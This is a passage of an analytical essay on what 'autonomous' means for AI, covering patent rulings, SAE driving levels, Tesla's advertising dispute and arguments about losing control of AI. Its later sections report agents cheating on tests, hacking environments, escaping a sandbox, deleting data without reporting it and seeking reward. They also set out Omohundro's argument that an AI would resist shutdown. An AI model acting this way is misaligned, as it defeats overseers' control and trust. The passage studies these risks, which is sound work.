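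An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal court reversed the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS in 2021, though its patent office doesn't examine whether applications meet the substantive requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that only a human can be an inventor, but it accepted an application that named Thaler as the person who had caused DABUS to generate the invention.

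Thaler also lost his copyright case. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a human being must be the author of a work in the first instance. It relied on provisions that make sense only for humans, such as those that base the length of copyright on the author's life. American law treats an employer, including a company, as the author of what its employees create, but the court held that this rule applies only to work that a human made. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court refused to consider this because he had not raised it before the Copyright Office. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as it had declined the patent case in 2023.

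Calling his machine autonomous did little for Thaler. Under statutes that reserve the role of inventor for humans, a machine doesn't qualify whether "autonomous" means that no person directed each step or that the machine chooses its own ends. The word had one legal effect, which was that Thaler gave up any claim to have contributed to the invention himself. An inventor who uses the same software and claims the human contribution has a better chance of getting a patent, and the dispute is then about how much that person contributed.

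## Product names, marketing and what users infer

The word "autonomous" can be very valuable to companies that sell cars and software, because buyers will pay for a machine that needs less of their attention. Advertisements seldom define the word, so buyers have to guess from a name like "Autopilot" how much of the work the product will do, and in a car a wrong guess can kill someone.

### Why the engineers gave the word up

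Carmakers and regulators commonly classify driving features by SAE International's J3016 standard. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts them into six levels according to what the person has to do while the feature is on.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Gives warnings or brief help at most | Drives |
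| **1** | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| **2** | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises throughout |
| **3** | Does all the driving, under limited conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| **4** | Does all the driving, under limited conditions, and can reach a safe stop by itself | Chooses the trip |
| **5** | The same, anywhere a typical driver could go | Chooses the trip |

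Manufacturers assign a driving feature's SAE level according to what they designed it to do, and SAE says no set of tests can establish the level conclusively. A Level 2 feature may finish a whole trip without the driver touching anything, but it is still Level 2 because its maker expects the driver to be watching. A Level 4 feature remains Level 4 during road tests even if a safety driver has to supervise it. The level describes who is supposed to do what, which is closer to what Bradshaw and colleagues call self-directedness than to competence.

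The SAE standard lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term for several reasons. Robotics researchers had used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but people gradually broadened it to mean simply "automated". Some now apply it only to Level 5 and others to every level, while some state laws apply it from about Level 3 upward. The term also obscures whether a car depends on outside help, such as data sent by other vehicles. SAE would call a car that needs such help for important functions "cooperative".

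Its last reason comes from law, where autonomy means the capacity for self-governance. SAE says even the most advanced driving systems lack this capacity because they "operate based on algorithms and otherwise obey the commands of users". The point about obeying users is stronger than the point about algorithms. Version C of the stock-keeping agent also runs on algorithms, and it has dropped its task for a bird catalog. The car differs from that agent because its user decides where it goes.

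George Nicols, a Toyota engineer who has worked on the standard since 2017, told Mobility Engineering that "autonomous" wrongly suggests "almost like a self-governance", since these systems are programmed and follow an algorithm. That is the weaker half of the argument. He made a stronger point when he added that nobody has built a vehicle that decides for itself what it wants to do. The interview first ran in a magazine named *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering*, which suggests that the standard has had little influence on ordinary usage.

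According to an old joke, a truly autonomous car told to drive to work would go to the beach instead. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, responds by dividing driving into three kinds of task. Strategic tasks involve deciding whether, when and where to go. Tactical tasks include overtaking and choosing a speed, and operational tasks include small corrections to stay in lane. Automation levels cover only tactical and operational tasks, so he sees no harm in calling a Level 5 car autonomous. He writes that strategic tasks will always be "user-determined".

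SAE draws its categories this way, which doesn't prove anything about what a future car could do, but the categories do handle the awkward cases well. A driverless taxi may pick its own next destination, say by waiting outside a stadium before the match ends, but the standard treats such choices as serving purposes that a dispatcher has defined. A car may also delay obeying an order. If a driver asks for the wheel halfway round a tight curve, a Level 4 system may hand it over gradually, and one driving in a close convoy may first move out of the convoy. Neither car has an end of its own, since both delay in order to get the person who gave the order there safely.

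### "Full Self-Driving" in California

Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" are both Level 2 systems. The company's website said that both required "active driver supervision" and did "not make the vehicle autonomous" (TimesLIVE, 2022). But from May 2021 Tesla's marketing also described a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The department, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading the public.

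The substitution test exposes the fault in the advertisement. If "self-driving" means what Tesla's own small print allowed, which is assistance under constant supervision, then it doesn't follow that the person in the driver's seat need do nothing. That promise required operational independence, which the product didn't have. The meaning shifts here from less independence to more, and the shift doesn't depend on the car choosing its own ends.

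Tesla's lawyers pointed to its many disclosures and argued that advertising full self-driving "capabilities" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves in the future, after software updates (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024). They also argued that "no reasonable person" would take the name literally. The DMV maintained that a disclaimer that contradicts a misleading label "does not cure the violation".

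The administrative law judge sided with the DMV after a five-day hearing in July 2025. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, which is openly hostile to Tesla, gives her reasoning. She thought "Autopilot" was ambiguous rather than plainly false, and that the ambiguity let Tesla mislead buyers and deny having meant to. She called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". She rejected the argument about future updates because Tesla had written its claims in the present tense. Attack of the Fanboy reported that the DMV didn't have to show that the names had fooled any particular person, since the law lets it act to prevent deceptive advertising.

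The DMV adopted the judge's decision on December 16, 2025, but softened the penalty. She had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other disputed name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On February 17, 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licenses (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

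Tesla is nevertheless suing to overturn the finding. In its complaint, dated February 13, Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars could drive safely without a person at the wheel (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). Outside California, Tesla has gone further and renamed the software. Electrek (2026) reported in May that it had become "Tesla Assisted Driving" in China, and The Munich Eye's *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism* reports that Tesla adopted the same name on its European websites in October. The new name is accurate and would pass the substitution test.

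Buyers who want their money back have a harder time than the regulator. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of California customers sue Tesla together, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports. The judges held that the customers couldn't show that all of them had seen Tesla's claim that every car sold since October 2016 had the hardware for full self-driving. The court did not rule on whether the claim was false, and the case continues. What buyers read besides the product's name hardly mattered to the DMV's case, but it can decide whether they may sue as a group.

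### Do buyers understand it from context?

Tesla's best evidence that drivers understand the name "Autopilot" is a survey it commissioned from a German market research firm. *Awareness and utilization of the Autopilot* (Weßner, 2016) reports answers from 675 German Tesla owners. When asked whether the name had made them believe that the car was fully autonomous and didn't need a supervising driver, 93% said no. About 98% said they understood that the driver must keep control at all times.

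The order of the questions weakens the survey's evidence about the name Autopilot. Owners answered six other questions before the one about the name, and several of those told them what the warnings said. One repeated the on-screen notice that Autopilot is "an assist feature" and works like the autopilot in an airplane. After that, owners would probably have been reluctant to admit they had thought otherwise. The survey also covered only owners, 99% of whom had used the system, and it can't show what the name suggested to them before they bought the car. Even so, 7% of the 675 owners, about 47 people, said the name had misled them about whether they needed to watch the road.

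The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them only the systems' names, without the brands. According to FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode*, 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The share was smaller for the other names, which included "Traffic Jam Assist" and "Driving Assistant Plus". The difference has to come from the names, since the drivers were told nothing else, though some will have recognized "Autopilot" and remembered news stories about it.

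The two surveys don't really conflict. People who have clicked through the warnings mostly know they are supposed to supervise, but those who know only the product's name often don't. Advertising reaches people in the second group, which may also include passengers and used-car buyers.

Experience doesn't necessarily clear up confusion about autonomous cars. A J.D. Power study covered by Streetsblog USA (2021) found that 37% of drivers accurately understood what an autonomous car can and can't do. Drivers who claimed to know a great deal were less likely to answer correctly, and only 32% of Tesla owners chose either of the right answers. The question was about autonomous cars in general, so an owner could get it wrong and still know how to use Autopilot. Electrek reports that Tesla's polling expert in the DMV case found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. Electrek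 is a somewhat partisan outlet, so I give the figure less weight, though the poll was Tesla's own.

People in the industry also have trouble with the vocabulary. In the Mobility Engineering article, a manager at the parts supplier Hitachi Astemo says that you can't go to sleep in the back of a Level 4 car because it may hand control back to you, but under the standard, that describes Level 3. Ed Niedermeyer, who had worked for an industry education group, recalled that after the *New York Times* described a Level 2 system as self-driving, its editors said that Americans don't understand the difference and that the paper doesn't expect them to.

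This evidence supports the claim that a name can make people think a machine needs less supervision than it does. It doesn't show that "autonomous" or "self-driving" leads people to think a car has aims of its own, because the survey questions were about keeping hands on the wheel and what cars can do. The bank-robbery experiments come closer to testing that, but they combined the two meanings, so we can't tell from them what effect the word alone would have had.

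### How software companies define their agents

Unlike SAE, companies that sell AI agents put independence at the center of their definitions. By 2025, six large suppliers had published explanations that are easy to compare.

OpenAI describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on the user's behalf. Amazon's cloud division says most explicitly that people set the goals and the agent chooses the actions to achieve them. IBM calls agents autonomous in their decision-making but adds that they need goals and rules from humans. Anthropic defines an agent as a system in which the language model directs its own processes and tool use, and keeps control over *how* it accomplishes a task. Nvidia says agentic AI autonomously solves complex, multi-step problems but doesn't specify whose problems they are. All five descriptions are consistent with "autonomous" meaning operationally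 independent, and none requires the agent to have chosen its purpose.

Google's cloud division is the exception, at least on a literal reading, because it has described agentic AI as able to set goals, as well as plan and carry out tasks, with minimal human intervention. Yet it also says that agents pursue goals on behalf of users. These descriptions are consistent only if the goals the agent sets are subgoals, like version B's aim of having potting soil in stock by April. A customer who took the first description literally would expect version D or C, and would be either disappointed or alarmed.

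These definitions are mostly sound, but a sales pitch based on them can mislead users. "You set the goal" sounds reassuring, and users can easily take it to mean that they needn't watch the system. Version B needed watching even though the company had set its goal, because it placed a hundredfold order of garden hoses in pursuit of that goal.

When American authorities have acted against inflated claims about AI products, the dispute has been about whether the product worked without human help. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app nate, with defrauding investors by telling them that AI completed purchases without human intervention. Prosecutors said the app automated effectively none of the purchases and that workers in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand. That August the Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, which sold a telephone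 agent that it said could replace human sales staff. The commission alleged that the claims were deceptive and that some small businesses had lost large sums. In both cases the authorities could check the claim by finding out who or what was doing the work. A claim that a product chooses its own ends would be much harder to check, and awkward for a company to defend.

### Moltbook

Early in 2026, many people believed for a few days that they were watching agents with aims of their own. Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January, is a Reddit-style discussion site where AI agents post and humans are only supposed to read. Agents debated whether they were conscious, set up a mock religion around lobsters and proposed ways to talk where humans couldn't follow. Screenshots spread quickly, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the activity there the most incredible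 "takeoff-adjacent" thing he had seen recently.

The agents had some operational independence. After an owner told an agent to join, it checked the site every few hours and could post without anyone approving the text. But the owner had chosen to send it there and could also tell it what to write about. A language model that reads other agents' posts about consciousness on a site for AI agents will readily write another post like them, much as it would continue a story.

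Some of the posts weren't independent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, looked into three widely shared screenshots about agents wanting private conversations. He traced two to accounts whose human owners were marketing messaging apps for AI, and found no sign that the third post existed. The security company Wiz then found the site's database exposed. The database listed about 1.5 million agents belonging to about 17,000 people, and the site had no way to verify whether an account was run by an AI agent or by a person with a script.

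That doesn't prove that every agent on Moltbook had only the aims its owner gave it. A transcript of posts can't settle the question, because an agent prompted to sound rebellious and an agent with a grievance could write the same words. It would help to read the owner's instructions, and to have the owner tell the agent to drop the subject and see whether it does.

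## Arguments about losing control of AI

The Moltbook posts alarmed people because they seemed to show machines developing aims of their own. But some of the most serious warnings about AI concern a machine that harms people while pursuing a goal somebody gave it.

Two arguments are easy to confuse because both end with an AI acting against the people who built it. In the *rebellion argument*, an AI comes to choose its own ends and turns against its makers. In the *subgoal argument*, an AI keeps the goal its makers gave it but pursues it by harmful means, such as seizing resources or preventing people from switching it off.

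### The rebellion argument

The rebellion argument is the plot of most films about robot uprisings, and it can be set out in four steps:

1. People will build an AI that can revise its final goals.
2. Once it revises them, it may adopt ends that conflict with the interests of its makers.
3. It will be able to act on those ends before anyone can stop it.
4. So its makers may lose control of it.

Premise 1 requires self-direction, and premise 3 requires operational independence. Version D of the stock-keeping agent satisfies only premise 1, because it invents projects but needs the manager's signature to start them. It could do harm only by getting her to sign something she shouldn't.

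*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, by Tosin Adewumi and colleagues, cites Totschnig for the claim that an AI can modify the goal people gave it. The paper argues that humanity faces an existential threat if the new goal is harmful to it.

Premise 1 of the rebellion argument is disputed. Totschnig and Dennis think machines could change their final goals, while Omohundro and Bostrom think a rational machine would nearly always refuse to. Some of the people best known for warning about AI catastrophe therefore reject the premise, so quoting Bostrom in support of it misrepresents his view.

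Premise 2 is plausible as a claim about what could happen, but it doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. An agent that can question its purpose might abandon a harmful purpose as easily as a harmless one. Someone who thinks the new ends would probably be hostile has to explain why.

### A robot that only plays chess

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagined a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The goal sounds harmless. He argued that the robot would nevertheless protect itself, rob banks and perhaps kill, and his reasoning gives the subgoal argument its best-known form:

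1. People give an AI a goal, and it chooses whichever available action it expects to serve that goal best.
2. For almost any goal, an AI can expect to achieve more if it keeps running, has more resources and keeps its goal unchanged.
3. So it will adopt these as subgoals, unless something counts against them.
4. The goals that people write down leave out much of what they care about.
5. So a capable AI may resist its makers, or take what belongs to others, in order to achieve the goal they gave it.

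Omohundro supports premise 2 with the example of a chess-playing robot whose roboticist tells nervous visitors that "we can always unplug it". The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. It also has a reason to acquire money for chess books and tutors, and more computers to improve its play. If someone tried to make it play checkers as well, it would resist because that would leave less time for chess.

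Suppose the robot wins five games a day and could run for another thousand days, which would give it 5,000 more wins. If it lets the roboticist unplug it now, it gets none. If it tries to block him and has a one-in-ten chance of success, its expected number of wins is 500, so a machine that counts only wins will try.

Under premise 4, nothing deters the robot from murder, because its designers were thinking about chess and included no penalty for murder in its goal. They could add a penalty for attacking people, and a penalty of 600 wins would be enough to prevent the attempt. But if the robot later found a method that worked 15% of the time, the attempt would be worth 750 wins and the penalty would no longer deter it. Omohundro proposes including "prosocial terms" in the goals of such systems and building laws and enforcement around them, as societies do for people.

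The robot pursues chess throughout the story and commits every crime as a means to it, so it never chooses an end of its own. Omohundro's slides, published on his website as Self-Aware Systems' *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014), define autonomous systems as ones that take actions to achieve goals "in ways not pre-planned by their designers". This sense is operational and close to Johnson and Verdicchio's run-time condition. The argument passes the substitution test because its conclusion still follows when this definition replaces "autonomous" throughout.

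The ability to choose its own ends might even make the robot safer. A human chess fanatic who found himself planning a murder could ask whether chess was worth it, but the robot can't, because chess is its only standard for judging anything.

The argument does depend on the robot having operational independence, or something equivalent. If a person had to approve each of the robot's actions, that person could refuse its plan to disable the roboticist. Approval works less well when the person can't tell what a step is for, as with a harmless-looking request to buy a longer power cable.

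Omohundro describes the drives as tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". In *The basic AI drives in one sentence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2016), he says the same logic covers almost any simple goal, as well as companies, committees and bacteria, but not "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off. The logic is also weaker for goals with an end date, since a robot whose goal is to win one game on Tuesday gains nothing by still running on Wednesday.

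*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a site hosted by Utrecht University, makes a sharper objection. A chess program searches among moves on a board. Its options don't include actions involving unplugging, banks or roboticists, so it can't choose them however good it gets at chess. The post accepts that a program with wider options might find the strategies Omohundro describes, and says that if we teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, we shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. But it argues that assuming such options from the outset begs the question.

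That objection is right about chess programs, and it identifies the condition on which the argument depends. Premise 1 is about *available* actions, which depend on what the AI can do and what it understands about the world. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more resources or continued operation could become useful to a system as a means, depending on its objective and constraints, but that this doesn't imply every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. They add that none of this requires consciousness or hostility. So the argument doesn't apply to a calculator, but it describes a risk that grows as people give AI systems broader tasks and access.

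### "Nothing short of magic"

Johnson and Verdicchio cited the chess robot as an example of confusion about autonomy. When people without a technical background hear that a machine has autonomy, they think of human autonomy. They imagine something with free will and interests of its own, and infer that programming can't control it. Johnson and Verdicchio think some scholars are misled by the same metaphor. They say Omohundro takes self-protection, a natural characteristic of humans and many other living things, and presents it as a property of advanced machines.

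They also object to what they call *sociotechnical blindness*, or losing sight of the people who design, launch and maintain AI. They argue that a chess robot could kill only if somebody had given it the sensors, mechanical parts and software to do so. Its goal also came from a person, or from a machine that a person designed. Anyone who supposes that the robot could act without a relevant command in its software is imagining machines that "conjure up acts out of nothing". They write that if this is what superintelligence means, it is "nothing short of magic".

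This criticism seriously weakens one way of arriving at the rebellion argument. Someone who reads that a car or a trading program is autonomous and concludes that it may come to want something else has made the mistake Johnson and Verdicchio describe. Their complaint about vocabulary is also fair. Omohundro, for example, asks readers to imagine how being unplugged looks from "the chess robot's point of view", and says the robot would behave like a paranoid sociopath.

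But the subgoal argument still holds when stated without terms from human psychology. Instead of "the robot has a drive to protect itself", we can write "plans in which the robot keeps running score higher than plans in which it doesn't". Nobody has to instruct the robot to protect itself, because it derives self-protection from its goal, just as version B derives an order for potting soil from the instruction to keep the shelves full.

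Johnson and Verdicchio's point about where goals come from doesn't count against Omohundro either, since he also assumes that a designer supplied the chess goal. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagined a machine that people tell to make everyone happy. It might operate on faces to fix a permanent smile, or kill everybody so that nobody is unhappy. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that such a machine would need a radical breakthrough before its choices resembled human freedom, but it doesn't need that kind of freedom, because both actions are means to the goal that people gave it.

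Their remaining claim is that programming and hardware limit even a machine that learns. They use it against Matthias's example of a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and runs into a child. They say its designers should have programmed it to avoid obstacles. That is good advice for a hazard designers can foresee, but it helps less when there are as many possible hazards as things the machine can do.

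Johnson and Verdicchio also concede that the command to pull a trigger might reach a robot's memory "indirectly by means of machine learning". This has become much more important since 2017. Developers don't write a language model's individual acts into its code. They train it on vast amounts of text and practice tasks, and it can then produce commands that no programmer thought of. Its programming still limits what it does, in the sense that its software produces every action. But nobody can read that software and list the actions it rules out, as Johnson and Verdicchio could when they said that a Roomba whose code never computes the square root of 2 will never compute it.

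### Cheating at chess, and at work

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward 2026) describes a real counterpart to the chess robot. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they can't beat. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly, but in 88% of its runs it hacked the environment, for instance by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of its 123 runs.

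No programmer had written an instruction to edit the board. Editing a board is very different from murder, though, and the experiment supports Johnson and Verdicchio on one point. The model could reach the file only because people had built an environment that let it. On this evidence, what the model could access limited it more effectively than its instructions did.

Limits on an AI's access can also fail. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nobody had granted them this access. They obtained it to do well on a task that people had set, like the robot in Omohundro's story that breaks into computers to improve its chess.

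The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat during ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, files the results under "loss of control". *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't cross. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

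| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | Google | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

The agent that deleted the file had no goal of its own. It was carrying out a request that hadn't mentioned the other team. These results therefore support premise 1 of the subgoal argument (agents look for whatever works) and premise 4 (instructions leave out much of what people care about). They are much weaker evidence for premise 2, because a cheating rate doesn't measure how often an agent hoards resources or resists shutdown.

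The spread in cheating rates also supports part of Johnson and Verdicchio's case. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and the lowest rate in the table is close to zero, so letting an agent work alone does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Developers probably have a good deal of influence over how often their agents cheat, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible.

Other tests give different rates but the same general picture. The UK government's AI Security Institute sets models to find a hidden "flag" in computer systems within stated limits, and counts any action outside those limits as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. When the institute's researchers asked the models about it afterward, the models described their actions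 as wrong less than half the time, and often described them as allowed. The institute thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules, in which case part of the measured cheating is closer to an honest mistake.

Unintended behavior also happens outside tests designed to provoke it. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

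Agents can also pick up bad methods from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

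In Vaid's experiments, the spread of cheating through a network of 256 agents can be explained without assuming that any agent wanted it to spread, although an observer might take it for a conspiracy. Each agent had an assigned task and a record of how others had passed it.

### Goals acquired in training

The harmful aims discussed so far have been means to a goal that somebody assigned. Training can also leave a system with a goal that nobody assigned and that the system didn't choose, and neither meaning of "autonomous" describes this case.

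Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, an automated *grader* scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. The process rewards results regardless of why the model produced them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The agent learned to run to the right, which looked the same as seeking the coin as long as the coin lay in that direction.

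The agent's designers wanted it to get the coin, but training gave it a tendency to run to the right. Running right was not its assignment, and it wasn't a subgoal either, since the agent did it whether or not it led to the coin. The agent also hadn't considered coins and decided against them.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a more worrying tendency of this kind. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it bases its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that cares about the developers' intentions, so observers can't tell them apart by watching them work.

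The researchers therefore changed what the models believed by training two copies of the same model on thousands of fake documents they had written, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

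| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early o3 version** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late o3 version** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The right-hand column of percentages shows results when the model believed that its developers' leadership wanted the task finished. The late version kept its promise anyway. It followed the grader in both cases, and whether it was honest depended on what it thought would score well. On 14 coding tests involving harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the preference for the grader over users and leadership also tended to grow during training.

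Before using the method on o3, the researchers tested it on other models they had trained to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please.

The result is limited evidence about products that people use. The o3 versions came from a training run without safety training, and the tests covered mostly programming. The fake documents may also have had side effects, since they made the early version break fewer promises whichever grader they described, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. Models can also recognize such a test, and one reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

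By the earlier check of whether an agent fills in a goal or replaces it, the late version was no longer simply working on its developers' assignment. Its choices changed when it learned what the grader rewards, and learning that the leadership wanted the opposite did little to stop this. But the experiment gives no sign that it chose the grader's approval as an end in the way a person chooses a career, by comparing it with other things worth pursuing. Nor is there any sign that it could have given up that goal.

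Højmark and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations for the behavior. A *terminal* reward-seeker treats the grader's approval as an end. An *instrumental* one seeks approval to protect some other objective, perhaps because developers are likely to modify a model that scores badly. Their measurement can't distinguish between the two. When no grader is watching, a terminal reward-seeker would have no approval to seek, and its behavior would be hard to predict, while an instrumental one would be free to pursue its other objective.

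In August 2026, Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* examined what cheating in training can lead to. Researchers trained a large model on many practice tasks that they knew a model could cheat on, to approximate a normal training run without the company's usual efforts to prevent cheating. The model learned to cheat and, InternetUA reports, went on to more serious misbehavior. The researchers created these conditions deliberately, so the experiment shows what carelessness could produce, not how current products behave.

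Acquired goals change both loss-of-control arguments. They provide a substitute for premise 1 of the rebellion argument, since an AI could have ends that conflict with its makers' without ever revising them. The subgoal argument also applies to acquired goals, because it doesn't depend on who supplied the goal. A model that had come to care about high scores would have the same reasons as the chess robot to gain resources and stay switched on. Højmark and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which a reward-seeker tries to seize control of the reward process.

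Johnson and Verdicchio's remark that people can always trace a robot's goal back to a designer's choice is true only in a causal sense. When a model breaks promises for points, people chose the tasks and built the grader, but no designer chose that behavior.

### Two papers against "full autonomy"

In 2025, two groups of researchers made nearly the same demand in the titles of their papers, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). Their scales of autonomy show that the two groups object to different machines, though a reader could easily cite both papers in support of one ban.

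Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much control the language model has over a program's operation. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model picks between two paths, then chooses which tools to use and how, then decides whether to continue for another step. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it. Their example of this level begins with a user's request, so even a fully autonomous agent works on a goal that someone gave it.

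The scale in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* comes from a 1990 model by the engineer Bernard Zeigler. At level 1 a system achieves objectives that others set, at level 2 it adapts to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it develops its own objectives.

| System | Mitchell and colleagues | *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* |
|---|---|---|
| **A coding agent that writes and runs any code it needs to fix a bug a user reported** | Fully autonomous | Level 2, because the user set the objective |
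| **Version B, placing stock orders with tools the company built** | Multi-step agent, one level below the top | Level 2 |
| **Version C, making its bird catalog with the same tools** | Multi-step agent, one level below the top | Fully autonomous, because it is at level 3 and nobody oversees it |
| **Version D, proposing projects that need a signature** | Well below the top | Level 3, but not fully autonomous, because a person oversees it |

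Each paper's ban would allow the system that the other is meant to prevent. Mitchell and colleagues' ban would allow version C if it never wrote code, and Adewumi and colleagues' ban would allow the coding agent if it worked only on the bug.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows with the control a user gives up, and that complete freedom to write and run code creates the potential to override human control. This is related to the subgoal argument. They doubt that AI agents have genuine agency in the philosophers' sense, which requires things like beliefs and desires, but this is consistent with their argument because it doesn't depend on agents having such agency.

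"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table mentions only creating and running code. A coding agent confined to a sealed-off computer fits the table's description but arguably not the definition. Many programmers now use agents that write and run code all day, so a rule based on the table would ban a common product, while a rule based on the definition would mostly require good confinement.

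*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* is less consistent. Its argument from existential threat begins with AI systems that modify their goals, which is level 3. It then says that autonomous weapons at level 2 without responsible oversight are enough for an existential threat. Such weapons adapt to their surroundings but don't set their own objectives. If they are enough, the danger comes from the missing oversight, and an AI can threaten humanity without being fully autonomous in the paper's sense. The claim about weapons may be right, but it needs a separate argument, because these weapons don't modify their goals. The paper also cites Mitchell and colleagues' finding that risk rises with autonomy as related support, although they measured a different kind of autonomy.

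### "It has no goals of its own"

Skeptics sometimes reply that AI is safe because it has no goals of its own. "Of its own" can mean that the AI chose the goal, or merely that nobody else gave it to the AI.

If "autonomous" means choosing one's own ends, the skeptic's premise is reasonable, because there is no good evidence that current systems choose their final ends. But that doesn't make them safe, since the chess robot didn't choose its end either, and neither did the agent that deleted another team's file. If "autonomous" means acting without approval, the late version of o3 is a counterexample to the premise. An argument equivocates if it uses the first meaning to make the premise true and the second to make it reassuring.

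The subgoal argument applies only to a system that has wide options and pursues its goal for long enough that resources and survival become useful. A chess program or a thermostat meets neither condition. A skeptic can therefore make a better argument, that a particular AI is safe because its goal is narrow and its options are few. This is a good argument where it is true, and someone can check that by looking at the system's tools and permissions. It becomes harder to make each time a company gives an agent a browser, a bank account and a month to work.

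People can lose control of an AI even when they set its goals, despite a related reassurance to the contrary. The makers of the chess robot set its goal but lost the ability to change that goal or stop the robot afterward. People set a goal at the start, but they need control for as long as the system runs. A person could even give a system the goal "choose your own goals", and a system that followed this instruction would be as hard to predict as one that had rejected its instructions.

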